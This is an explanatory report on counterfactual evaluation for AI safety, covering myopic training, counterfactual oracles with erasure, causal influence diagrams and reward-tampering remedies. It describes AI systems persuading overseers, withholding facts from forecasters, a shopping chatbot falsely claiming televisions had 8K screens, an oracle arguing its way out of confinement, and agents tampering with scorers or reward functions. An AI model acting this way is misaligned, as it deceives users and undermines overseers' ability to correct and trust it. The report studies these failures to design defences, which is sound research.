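# Counterfactual evaluation of AI agents: whether it can be well defined, hard to exploit and still useful

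## Why an AI's reward might be based on a world it did not influence

Counterfactual evaluation scores an AI system by what happens, or by what somebody would judge, in a world that the system's output did not influence. The idea belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. When the reward depends on what people believe or do, the program can get a higher reward by changing their beliefs or behaviour. Counterfactual evaluation is meant to remove that possibility.

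In this report, the agent is the AI system that receives the reward, whether it answers questions or proposes and takes actions. The overseer is the person or system whose judgement sets the reward. The forecaster is whatever produces the forecast used in the reward, such as a person, a market or another AI model. One person can be both overseer and forecaster, such as a shop owner who rates a plan on a hunch about next year's sales.

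### Rewarding an agent now for results that come later

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward after its first action, r₂ the reward after its second and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0, only r₁ counts, so the agent has no incentive to influence later events. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) see a safety benefit in this and use it in *MONA*, a training method that pairs short-sighted training with an overseer's forward-looking approval. An agent that gains nothing from tomorrow's reward has no reason to use today's action to prepare a way of cheating for it, even if the preparation is too subtle for any human to spot.

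Rewarding an AI only for short-term results leads to bad planning. Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI adviser for a plan. A new oven would cost £6,000 in the first month and bring in an extra £1,000 in each of the next eleven months, a gain of £5,000 over the year. An adviser whose reward is the first month's profit gets 6,000 less for suggesting the oven than for suggesting nothing, so it learns to suggest nothing.

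Immediate scores mislead in richer settings too. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che et al., 2026) compared pairs of positions from eight strategy games. In 8–68% of the pairs, depending on the game, the position with the higher current score ended in the worse result. In Freeciv, an open-source empire-building game, this happened in 55% of pairs from the first tenth of the game and 8% from the last, so the score was less reliable early in the game, when more planning remained.

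The usual fix is to give the reward immediately and base its size on a forecast of the action's later results. In the bakery, an accountant reads the adviser's plan and forecasts a one-year profit of £5,000, and the adviser receives a reward of 5,000 the same afternoon, so the oven now brings a higher reward than doing nothing. The owner could instead wait a year and reward the real profit, but then each lesson would take a year, and for some questions waiting is impractical. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a system that advises on how to have a healthy climate a hundred years from now. If its reward depended on the real result, the first one would come after a century, and everyone would have lived with the advice in the meantime.

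There is decent evidence that forecasts help. Liu's group played saved Freeciv positions forward to the end of the game, trained a language model on the results to predict which of two positions would finish better, and used its predictions to reward a game-playing agent during play. In the training phase that began with 80 turns left, the agent improved by 8.94 points, 77% more than an agent that learned from the final score alone. The quality of the forecaster mattered a great deal. On pairs where the current score misleads, the trained model picked the better position 77.5% of the time, while leading general-purpose models did so 26–34% of the time, which is worse than chance. But the final score still counted in the agent's reward, so the experiment measures what a forecast adds to a delayed reward and gives little evidence about how well a forecast works on its own. *MONA* tests this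 more directly in a small grid game. Farquhar and colleagues found that an agent looking one step ahead did the task when the forecast was accurate, but needed a longer horizon to do well once they had added enough noise.

### Two incentives that return with the forecast

Filan (2025), interviewing the *MONA* co-author David Lindner, raised the limiting case in which the forecast equals the true long-run value of each action. Rewarding that forecast immediately is then the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, so it restores the foresight and any bad strategy that ordinary training would have favoured.

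Real forecasts fall short of that limit, so the adviser has a second way to gain reward, which is to make the accountant too optimistic. Suppose the adviser has learned that roadworks will close the street for part of the year, cutting the oven's benefit from £5,000 to £2,000. If it leaves the roadworks out of its proposal, the forecast stays at £5,000 and the adviser gets 3,000 in reward for a benefit the oven won't provide.

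An experiment has shown something close to this. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of the chat, before they found out whether the product suited them. Such a rating is partly a forecast of how well the purchase will turn out. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. On the experiment's scale, buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, so the average customer ended up worse off than one who had bought nothing. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the models on offer had 8K screens, when neither did. The customers in training were language models, so some caution is warranted about the size of the effect, though not much about its direction.

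The adviser's other incentive is to make the world match the forecast, which can earn it a reward even if the accountant makes no mistakes. For example, its plan might postpone all maintenance to month thirteen. Profit for the year really is high, the accountant correctly predicts this, and the adviser is rewarded for a plan that the owner will regret. Or the plan might tell the owner to show the forecast to the bank, which offers a low-interest loan because of it, and the loan makes the forecast come true. A better accountant makes this worse, because they are more likely to predict that the trick will work. Filan's example was a company structure that promises large profits because of some sketchy conduct further down the line, where the person judging it notices the profits but misses the conduct. Lindner agreed that a prediction market (in which people trade on what will happen) could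 have this problem, because only some traders need to realise that the plan leads to a high measured result for the future reward to affect the present one.

The forecaster may have an incentive of its own. If the accountant earns a bonus for accuracy, any forecast that comes true earns it, including a gloomy one. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors read the prediction and lose confidence, the company fails, and the system is rewarded for being right. An adviser rewarded for the accuracy of its own forecasts is in the same position.

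Another approach is to judge after the outcome instead of before it. Liang's group tried a version of this, showing the simulated customer how the purchase had turned out before asking for a rating. Ratings and real benefit then rose together. The outcome was still a forecast, because a language model made it up, but that model's prediction can leave out whatever the chatbot told the customer. Farquhar and colleagues warn that judging by outcomes rewards the agent for whatever steps led to them, including steps that no overseer understood. They recommend judging by foresight and dealing with persuasion by other means. Both positions seem right about the danger they describe. Judging after the fact helps guard against a persuasive pitch that could sway a forecast, but it rewards the agent for arranging events and how they look.

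### Incentives as arrows

"Incentive" here is a claim about the reward and does not depend on the agent having wishes. A causal influence diagram makes the claim checkable. It is a picture in which boxes stand for the agent's action, the reward and whatever else matters, and an arrow from one box to another means that the first affects the second. For the bakery, with the reward paid on the day of the forecast, it looks like this:

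```
plan → accountant's opinion → forecast → reward
plan → the bakery's year
```

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if being able to set that variable directly, as well as choose its own action, would raise the highest reward it can expect. Everitt and colleagues define this in the paper with the bankruptcy example, where they call it an intervention incentive. They prove that, once arrows that bring the agent useless information are removed from the diagram, a control incentive over a variable is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the reward.

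So the adviser has a control incentive over the accountant's opinion but none over the bakery's year, because the accountant forecasts before the year begins and nothing that happens later can change the reward. *MONA* contains a theorem to the same effect: the short-sighted agent has a control incentive over the overseer's approval but none over later events, while an ordinary agent has one over everything to the end of the task. The adviser gains from postponing maintenance only because the accountant expects it to raise profit, and would lose nothing if the profit failed to appear, so that plan isn't quite a counterexample. Under a delayed reward, the adviser's gain would depend on what happened during the year instead of on what the accountant expected.

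An agent can also have an incentive to change something without being able to change it. The adviser in the bakery might gain from a more cheerful accountant but have no way to cheer the accountant up, for instance if the accountant never reads the adviser's covering letter and works from a bare list of costs. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises the definition above for counting things that the agent cannot feasibly bring about. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates whether a variable is useful to control from whether it is possible to control. The first depends on the arrows from the variable to the reward, and the second on the arrows from the action to the variable. An agent can be expected to use its action to steer a variable when control is both useful and possible.

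The diagrams show that an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is. Leaving out an arrow also assumes that one thing does not directly affect another, and a capable agent may find a route that the designers did not include. In the Super Mario video game, for example, the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code, which no sensible diagram of the game would have included.

### Cutting an arrow

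If steering needs an unbroken chain from action to variable to reward, a designer can prevent it by breaking the chain at any point. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may get more reward by making the user more emotional and therefore easier to predict. The paper breaks this chain by instead rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions, but it is still rewarded for choosing posts that the user already likes.

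The reward in that design comes from a world in which the user's opinions stayed as they were. Counterfactual evaluation generalises this approach. It leaves the real world as it is and bases the reward on an imagined or deliberately preserved copy that the agent's output did not affect. For the system that predicts bankruptcies, the copy is a world where nobody reads the prediction. Designers can create such a world in practice by sometimes hiding the prediction from everyone and scoring it only on those occasions.

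Whether this works depends on three things, and the bakery example raises a problem with each. The first is whether the uninfluenced world is well defined. "The world the adviser did not influence" could mean a bakery with no adviser, a bakery whose adviser recommended nothing, or the present bakery with an accountant who has never dealt with the adviser. The same plan may get a different score in each, so the designer has to choose one and then say what would have happened in it.

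Another problem is that a capable agent may still exploit the reward, either through the forecaster or through the choice of counterfactual. The recommender's click model is only safe if it predicts what the original user would have clicked. If its training data come from users whom earlier posts have already changed, the reward again depends on the recommender's influence. Likewise, an accountant who has spent months reading the adviser's reports can no longer judge the next one free of the adviser's influence.

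The last criterion is usefulness. A prediction of next week's share price can be checked even if nobody reads it, so little is lost by hiding it. But if nobody acts on a plan for a bakery, the year's profit will be the same whether the plan was good or bad, and a reward based on that profit cannot teach the adviser anything. The owner wanted a forecast-based reward because it measured what the plan would do, and wrongly cutting the causal link from the plan to the profit removes that measurement.

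## Paying only for answers that nobody reads

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) worked out how to score only the hidden forecasts of an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. He called this design a counterfactual oracle, and later papers credit it to him and Xavier O'Rorke.

Armstrong assumed the worst about the oracle's abilities. A user called Alice asks the questions, and the oracle can find an argument that would persuade her to release it from its confinement, after which it would collect the highest possible reward. The designer therefore needs a reward that the oracle cannot increase by getting Alice to read something. Such a reward would also deal with milder cases, such as the self-fulfilling bankruptcy forecast.

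### From the question to the reward

Suppose Alice asks for a company's profit next year.

1. She words the question so that a machine can check the answer later, for example against one figure in the company's published accounts.
2. The oracle puts its answer in a sealed store.
3. A random draw decides what happens next. Usually the answer goes to Alice, but on rare occasions, say one time in a hundred, the draw produces an erasure event.
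4. If the draw releases the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the episode ends. (An episode runs from a question to its reward.) Only then does Alice read the answer.
5. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. The store keeps a copy, and when the accounts come out an automatic system compares the two, gives the oracle its score and ends the episode.

Everitt and colleagues analysed this procedure with the causal diagrams described earlier. Each outcome of the draw removes a different arrow:

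```
released:  answer → Alice → the company's year     reward = 0
erased:    answer → reward ← the company's year
```

The oracle can influence the company only when Alice reads its answer, and it would gain from doing so only when the draw erases the answer. It therefore never has both the ability and the incentive in the same episode.

### Why the expected outcome is the best answer

Write F for the quantity that Alice asks about, o for the oracle's answer and E for the erasure event. I_E is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it does not. The oracle's reward is

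R′ = I_E · S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true expectation, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. One such rule is S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Take a company that is equally likely to make 0 or 12. A forecast of 6 scores −36 either way. A forecast of 12 scores 0 half the time and −144 the other half, an average of −72, so the forecaster does better with 6, which is the expected profit.

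Released answers earn 0, so the average reward for an answer o comes entirely from the erased cases:

average reward = P(E) × (average of S(F, o) when E happens)

In those cases nobody has read o, so o does not affect the company's year. F therefore does not depend on o, as the scoring rule requires, and the best answer is the expected value of F given erasure, written E(F | E), where the first E means "expected value of" and the second is the erasure event. The probability of erasure, P(E), multiplies the reward for every answer equally, so making erasure rarer does not change which answer is best.

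The oracle has to answer before the draw, so the answer that Alice reads is the one that would have scored best if nobody had read it. Armstrong's persuasive argument would be a poor profit forecast and would lower the oracle's average reward.

The method also works for events. If F is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the best answer is the event's probability. Alice can ask many questions under one draw and add up the scores.

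### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong tried the design on 26 fictional companies, numbered from 0 to 25. Company i made an average profit of 23 − i, with some random variation, so the best company averaged 23 and the worst lost 2. A small neural network (a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights) forecast the profit of a company picked at random. If nobody read the forecast, the company made its ordinary profit. If people did read it, the profit became

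0.7 × unread profit + 0.6 × forecast

and the network learned only from the erased forecasts.

Suppose a company makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads the oracle's forecast, and 4.2 + 0.6p if people read a forecast of p. If the oracle forecasts 6 and people read it, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Armstrong concluded that the oracle can never be right in public unless the profit is 0, which is true if the oracle reports the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast. A forecast that allows for its own effect can be right, and here it must be 10.5, the only solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p.

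The network's error on erased forecasts fell as training went on, while its error on published forecasts fell at first and then levelled off. The plateau follows from the formula, in which a published forecast equal to the unread profit always misses by 30%, giving an average squared error of about 15 across the 26 companies. Early in training, the published forecasts were more accurate than the erased ones, because the network was more or less guessing and profits moved towards whatever it guessed.

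Without erasure, a proper scoring rule can reward the oracle in this example for forecasting ever higher profits. Armstrong gives a family of proper scoring rules that includes S(F, o) = 2oF − o². For erased forecasts, this rule has the same best answer as −(F − o)². But if people read the forecast for the company above, F becomes 4.2 + 0.6o and the score becomes 8.4o + 0.2o², which keeps growing as o grows.

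The drawback is that Alice reads 6 and the company makes 7.8. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to counterfactual questions because the assumption that nobody reads the answer is false once Alice has read it. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. The objection has less force if Alice only wants to know which company will do best, because publication in this example multiplies every profit by 1.3 and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Other rules can change the ranking. In a companion experiment on a different kind of oracle, Armstrong let publication add 10 to the profit of even-numbered companies and subtract 10 from odd-numbered ones. With a rule like that, the company that would make the most if nobody read the answer can be a bad pick.

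### What the proof takes for granted

The proof treats the scorer as a fixed formula, but in practice it is a machine or a person. Armstrong allows Alice to judge outcomes herself, provided she has the discipline to do it without knowing the forecast. A machine avoids that difficulty if its task is simple, like subtracting one number from another. Harder questions need a more complicated scorer. In response to Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, one entrant proposed having an oracle predict the best posts on a research forum, with a machine-learning model judging how closely the predictions matched the real posts. The entrant conceded that the oracle might produce text that attacks the judging model, in which case a cruder comparison would have to be used.

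Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, initially argued that a simple scorer would rule out such attacks. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner replied that even a simple scorer is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, and Dai came to accept much of this. Training might produce an oracle that makes its answers accurate or one that makes the scorer's output high, and the two behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper with the scorer. Erasure therefore protects the scoring from anyone who might have read the answer, but the scorer still needs protection from the oracle.

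The draw should come after the answer, and the oracle should be unable to influence or predict it. Under the rule −(F − o)², the best possible score is 0, which is also the reward for a released answer, so an oracle that could influence the draw would gain by preventing erasure. Under a rule that gives positive scores, it would gain by causing erasure. If the oracle can tell that Alice will read the answer, it knows its reward will be 0 whatever it says, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer an accurate answer to a harmful one.

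The last assumption is that an oracle's answer to a question can affect only its reward for that question. Alice can undermine this by asking again as soon as she loses an answer, so Armstrong tells her to wait until the outcome is known.

A more basic objection is that an oracle could answer every question with the persuasive argument. The draw would soon release one of these answers, Alice would read it and free the oracle, and the oracle could then collect as much reward as it liked. But the episode has already ended with a reward of 0 by the time Alice reads the answer, so freeing the oracle adds nothing to its reward for that question. The strategy helps the oracle only if rewards from later episodes count, and the designer decides whether they do, just as γ = 0 makes the agent in the previous section ignore later rewards.

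This settles what the reward favours, but training might still produce an oracle that acts to raise later rewards. Commenters on Dai's post discussed when it would, and one of them, Ofer, described a procedure that scrambles all of a model's weights whenever it fails an episode and leaves them unchanged when it succeeds. Each update depends only on the current episode. But a model lasts for long only if it keeps succeeding, so the procedure favours any model that uses its answer in one episode to make the next question easier.

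Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, instead adjusts the weights in whatever direction would have improved the current score, so it pushes against a model that gives up accuracy now for an easier question later. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wrote in the same discussion that most algorithms in use roughly converge to maximising the reward within each episode. Evan Hubinger, also a safety researcher, was less reassured because he thought models with longer-term aims might be simpler or easier for training to find, especially where one episode's actions affect the next. The reply to the objection therefore seems right about what the reward favours, and it seems to be fairly good but not conclusive evidence about what ordinary training produces.

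### The price of rare erasure

The oracle can learn only from erased answers, because only they are scored. If the draw erases 1% of answers, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would need nearly 14 years, and would have a 37% chance of getting no scored answer in the first 100 questions. Each score arrives only when the outcome is known, so the oracle can't learn from a forecast for next year until a year has passed. Armstrong's network ignored the released episodes. A learning algorithm that treated their zeros as feedback would learn less easily, since about 99 in every 100 signals would be 0 regardless of the answer.

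Erasing more answers speeds up the learning but leaves users without those answers. Suppose that losing an answer costs the user k, and that an answer from an oracle trained on n scored examples costs the user c/n through its errors. If the draw erases n out of N questions, the total cost is roughly

kn + cN/n

which is smallest when n = √(cN/k). If c/k is 100, meaning that an oracle with only 100 training examples is no better than having no answer, the best choice is to erase 1,000 of 10,000 questions or 10,000 of a million. The share drops from 10% to 1%, so rare erasure makes sense for an oracle that answers a great many questions and is expensive for one that answers few.

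Medicine has a close parallel. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and treatment makes the scores look wrong. For example, if doctors give aspirin to pregnant women with a high predicted risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure, fewer of those women develop it. A new score fitted to the results would underestimate the risk for similar women. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from a random group of patients and fitting the next version to that group alone.

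They estimated the best size of this group for a population with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, using published figures and synthetic data. One method gave 10,271 women, or about 2.6%, and another gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same at both sizes (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little near the optimum, though a group that is too small is worse than one that is too large. They also prove that if prediction error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best group size grows with the square root of the population, as in the calculation above.

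The disadvantage falls on the women in the withheld group. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that they can still get the same treatments, but their doctors decide without the score. Comparing this control group with everyone else can show whether the score does any good. An oracle's erased questions could also serve as a control group. One commenter on Armstrong's contest suggested compensating users who lose an answer through "erasure insurance", which should be cheap if erasure is rare.

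In the medical case, even "untouched" patients may be affected by the score, because doctors who have used it for years may learn its patterns and apply them to patients whose scores they never see. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat this as a lasting change in ordinary practice, which the next version of the score should reflect anyway. That is reasonable for a risk score, but less reasonable for an oracle whose earlier answers may have been the problem.

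### Versions with predictions in place of rewards

Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that it did not. The oracle can be a sequence predictor, a system that takes a series of past observations and predicts the next one. When an erasure happens, the series includes an extra marker, e. To get a counterfactual answer, the user has the system predict what comes after the history h followed by e. If nothing leaks, the next observation x has the same probability whatever the prediction was:

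P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′) for any two predictions p and p′

Without the marker, the prediction takes its own effect into account. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the prediction, an accurate predictor would give 6 with the marker and 10.5 without it. Armstrong suggests using such a gap to measure how manipulative a prediction could be. The measure is crude because it also includes harmless effects, such as investors backing a good company after reading a fair forecast.

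Some researchers would ask the AI what would happen if its answer were erased, without erasing it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes this for a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability of an event on the assumption that its output is deleted at once. A second copy of the system would assess whether showing the answer to people could cause harm. No answers are lost to erasure this way. But the paper acknowledges that if the assumed situation contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could count as correct. Real erasures avoid this problem because they provide examples of the assumed situation.

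Christiano applied the same idea to human oversight. In his scheme, described in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an autonomous system makes many decisions, such as buying and selling assets. For each decision, it consults a human with a small probability, say 0.001%. Otherwise it predicts what the human would have said and acts on the prediction. A system making a million decisions a day would consult someone about ten times. That person could spend hours on each case, or oversee a warehouse of machines.

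The probability of consulting the human can be very small, but for most systems it cannot be zero, because the human needs some practice to remember the job and the predictor needs examples. A capable predictor may need few examples, because it can learn from other things people say and do. For instance, someone who asks for a set of boxes to be handled carefully would presumably object to a plan that drops them. A weaker predictor would have to consult the human regularly, though many similar systems could share the results.

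Christiano's Arbital essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the cases to check should be chosen after the system has acted. If the system cannot predict which decisions will become training examples, there can be no noticeable difference between those decisions and the rest, so good behaviour on the checked decisions is good evidence about the others. An ordinary training set collected in advance gives no such assurance, because the world may change or a pattern in the data may later fail to hold. Dai points out that Armstrong's erasure does the same thing as choosing cases afterwards, since erasing an answer amounts to choosing that episode for training.

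Armstrong's scheme hides the answer from everyone who could affect the outcome, whereas Christiano's shows a human the context of the decision and then asks them to judge it. Christiano argues that with a strong enough predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the human would also have made. If a misleading account of a trade would win the human's approval, an accurate predictor will predict that approval, and the system will make the trade.

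## Rewarding the agent by what an uninfluenced overseer would have said

Erasure occasionally creates a situation the agent has not influenced, but the erased answers are lost. A designer can also calculate what would have happened in that situation without creating it. In Christiano's scheme, the predictor would forecast the verdict of a human who had never seen the misleading account of the trade, and the system would act on that verdict.

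### Working out a rating that nobody gave

Suppose an agent submits a plan with a covering letter, and the overseer's rating follows the formula

rating = u + 0.5 × persuasion

Here u is the merit of the plan plus noise, such as the overseer's mood that day, and persuasion measures how hard the letter pushes. The overseer reads a letter with a persuasion of 2 and gives a rating of 4.4. Three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, recover the rating that the overseer would have given without the push:

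1. Infer the background facts from what happened, a step called abduction. Since 4.4 = u + 0.5 × 2, u is 3.4.
2. Change the action. Set persuasion to 0 and leave u as it is.
3. Predict again. The rating is now 3.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.4.

The agent receives a reward of 3.4. With a persuasion of 4, its rating would have been 5.4, but the first step would have subtracted 2 instead of 1, so the reward would still have been 3.4. But a better plan raises u and therefore raises the reward.

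Abduction separates this from an ordinary forecast. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) draws the distinction for systems that generate video of what would have happened if a car had driven differently. Direct prediction uses only the events up to the decision and the new action, while a counterfactual also uses what happened afterwards, so that the other drivers move as they did. If overseers rate plans like this one 3.0 on average without a covering letter, direct prediction gives 3.0, and the agent gets no credit for a plan that is better than most.

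Abduction also takes the most computation of any step, according to *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025), because it runs the model backwards from results to causes. In the rating formula it takes one subtraction, but a real overseer's verdict has many hidden causes. *Look Back* (2026) trains agents on counterfactuals from a learned model of the world, which is run backwards to recover the noise and then forwards with a different action. It includes a proof that such a model can give exact counterfactuals even if it is wrong about how the noise is distributed, because the error cancels between the two passes. The model must be invertible, meaning that each outcome corresponds to only one value of the noise.

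The formula also has to be the right one, and data about ratings may not be enough to find it. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) gives the example of Bob, who goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and 10% of those she misses. When both have missed a party, the probability that Bob would have gone if Ann had depends on why he misses parties. If he misses Ann's parties only when he is ill, the answer is about 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then always does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%, because he stayed away when she did and so was not angry. Both explanations fit the same attendance record. If the mechanism is unknown, the paper's method can only narrow the answer to a range, here 89% to 100%.

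The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose half of all overseers are gullible and add a full point for each unit of persuasion, while the other half add nothing. The average rating at each level of persuasion is the same as under the original formula. But if a letter with a persuasion of 2 gets a rating of 4.4, the untouched rating is now either 2.4 or 4.4, not the 3.4 that the original formula gives. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the general point that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the details of the causal model, including how the noise enters. "What the overseer would have said" is therefore well defined only once the designer has chosen a causal model, and an agent may be able to exploit a wrong one.

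### Two worlds in one diagram

A twin network is a causal diagram that shows the real world and the counterfactual world side by side. Balke and Pearl give both worlds the same background variables, because changing an action does not change the facts that were there already. For the overseer it looks like this:

```
real world:       letter    →  rating given
                                    ↑
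both worlds:      plan      →  merit, mood
                                    ↓
untouched world:  no letter →  rating not given  →  reward
```

A chain of arrows runs from the plan through its merit to the reward, so better plans get more reward. The letter affects only the overseer's actual rating, and no arrow leads from that rating to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive over the real overseer's opinion. Everitt and colleagues drew the counterfactual oracle the same way in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. Erasure events are samples from the bottom row of such a diagram, and Pearl's three steps compute that row.

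A designer could instead penalise the agent for the gap between the two rows, which is 1 point in the example. Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain why this is worse in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*. An agent that loses reward when a person's opinions drift from the baseline still has a control incentive over those opinions, because it gains by holding them in place. A recommender system with such a penalty might stop its users from developing new interests. An agent rewarded from the bottom row gains nothing by changing the opinions or preserving them.

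They call this kind of reward a path-specific objective because it counts an action's effects along only some causal paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes two of the schemes below in the same way: an agent that takes its goal from the untouched world, and a way of learning a goal that the agent cannot influence. The weakness of the approach is that ignoring an effect does not prevent it. The agent loses no reward if its letter accidentally misleads the overseer, and Ward's group note that a recommender could still trap its users in an echo chamber.

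### Taking the goal from the untouched world

Overseers also set and correct an agent's goal, meaning the reward function that turns outcomes into reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that pursues the goal it would have been given if it had followed a baseline policy, a fixed and harmless way of behaving. It chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

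R(S₁; G̃₁) + R(S₂; G̃₂) + …

where Sᵢ is the state of the real world at step i and G̃ᵢ is the goal that the overseer would have set by then under the baseline policy. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this agent earns reward for what it does to the real world. Only the standard of judgement comes from the untouched one.

Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The overseer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the overseer's square, the reward function changes to +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. The agent can cheat by stepping on two other squares. One switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1, and the other does the same for diamonds. A standard agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything.

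Now suppose that the baseline policy is to walk to the overseer and stay there. The counterfactual agent evaluates a plan as follows:

1. It predicts what would happen under the plan, including any changes to its reward function.
2. From this it infers what the overseer really intends.
3. It predicts which reward functions an overseer with those intentions would have set under the baseline policy.
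4. It scores the events predicted in the first step by those reward functions.

The agent concludes that the overseer would have asked for diamonds, so it collects them. Stepping on the cheating squares would change its actual reward function but not the one it uses for scoring.

Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, such an agent has only one possible reason to interfere with its actual reward function, which is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. They assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions, that it carries no information about how the world works, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which function is installed. Real systems may break these assumptions. For example, if people can see an agent's reward function, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them it will cooperate.

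They compare this with an agent that treats everything the overseer does as evidence about the intended goal. That agent never observes the goal, so it cannot learn from experience how the evidence relates to it, and the designer has to specify the relation in advance. The counterfactual agent needs to know how the overseer's corrections respond to events, which it can learn by observation, provided the overseer would follow the same rules in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The untouched goal is therefore easier to determine than the intended one, but only relative to a baseline policy that someone must choose.

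An agent rewarded this way may ignore a real correction that the overseer would not have made under the baseline policy. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) acknowledges this problem and proposes a different counterfactual for people who want actual control. Suppose that an overseer can press a button to switch the agent from goal A to goal B. A hidden random device presses the button itself 1% of the time and jams it 1% of the time. The agent earns reward for goal B only if the device pressed the button, and for goal A only if the device jammed it. It gains nothing by influencing the overseer, because the overseer's choices never determine which goal is rewarded. But when the agent sees that the button has been pressed, the device might have pressed it, so the agent's best choice is to pursue goal B. The overseer keeps control as long as the agent cannot tell whether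 the overseer or the device pressed the button.

### Learning a goal or choosing one

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their goal while pursuing it, and ask when this counts as learning at all. They imagine three instructions to a new agent about an envelope:

- "Maximise the reward written in this envelope an hour ago." The agent cannot change the past, so it can only find out what the goal is.
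- "Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour." The agent can write its own.
- "Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we had not turned you on." The agent can still write its own message, but doing so tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

The third instruction is a computed counterfactual, and it is as safe from the agent's pen as the first.

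To make the idea exact, they use a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as a goal. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. Write h for the history of what the agent has done and seen, μ for the environment, and R for a reward function. A way of learning a goal is uninfluenceable if it satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summing over all environments μ

A learning method is uninfluenceable if the environment fixes the probability of each goal and the agent's experience matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals an answer that was already settled, so the child's method is uninfluenceable.

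A weaker condition is that the method is unriggable, meaning that the average goal the agent can expect to end up with is the same whatever it does. Every uninfluenceable method is unriggable, because nobody can expect evidence to push their beliefs in a direction chosen in advance. However, an unriggable method can still be influenceable. Suppose that each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability. The chance of each career is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the method is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the method is influenceable, because the goal depends on which parent the child asks and is not fixed by facts about the family.

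A commenter on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, a post relating this work to the analysis by Everitt's group, suggested an analogy with medical trials. A drug that cures half its patients and harms the other half can have no effect on average, although it affects every patient. Unriggability resembles a zero average effect, and uninfluenceability resembles a zero effect on each patient.

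A chess example shows why the stronger condition matters. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it gets 1 if its side loses. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is one half whether or not it swaps, so the method is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then tries to lose, which is the opposite of what the designer wanted.

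Riggable methods are worse. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that asking the mother also gives 1 less reward than asking the father, whichever career is the goal. The child still asks her, because the 10 − 1 = 9 from banking is more than the 1 from medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable method never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind, and that any riggable method would produce one after some relabelling of its goals.

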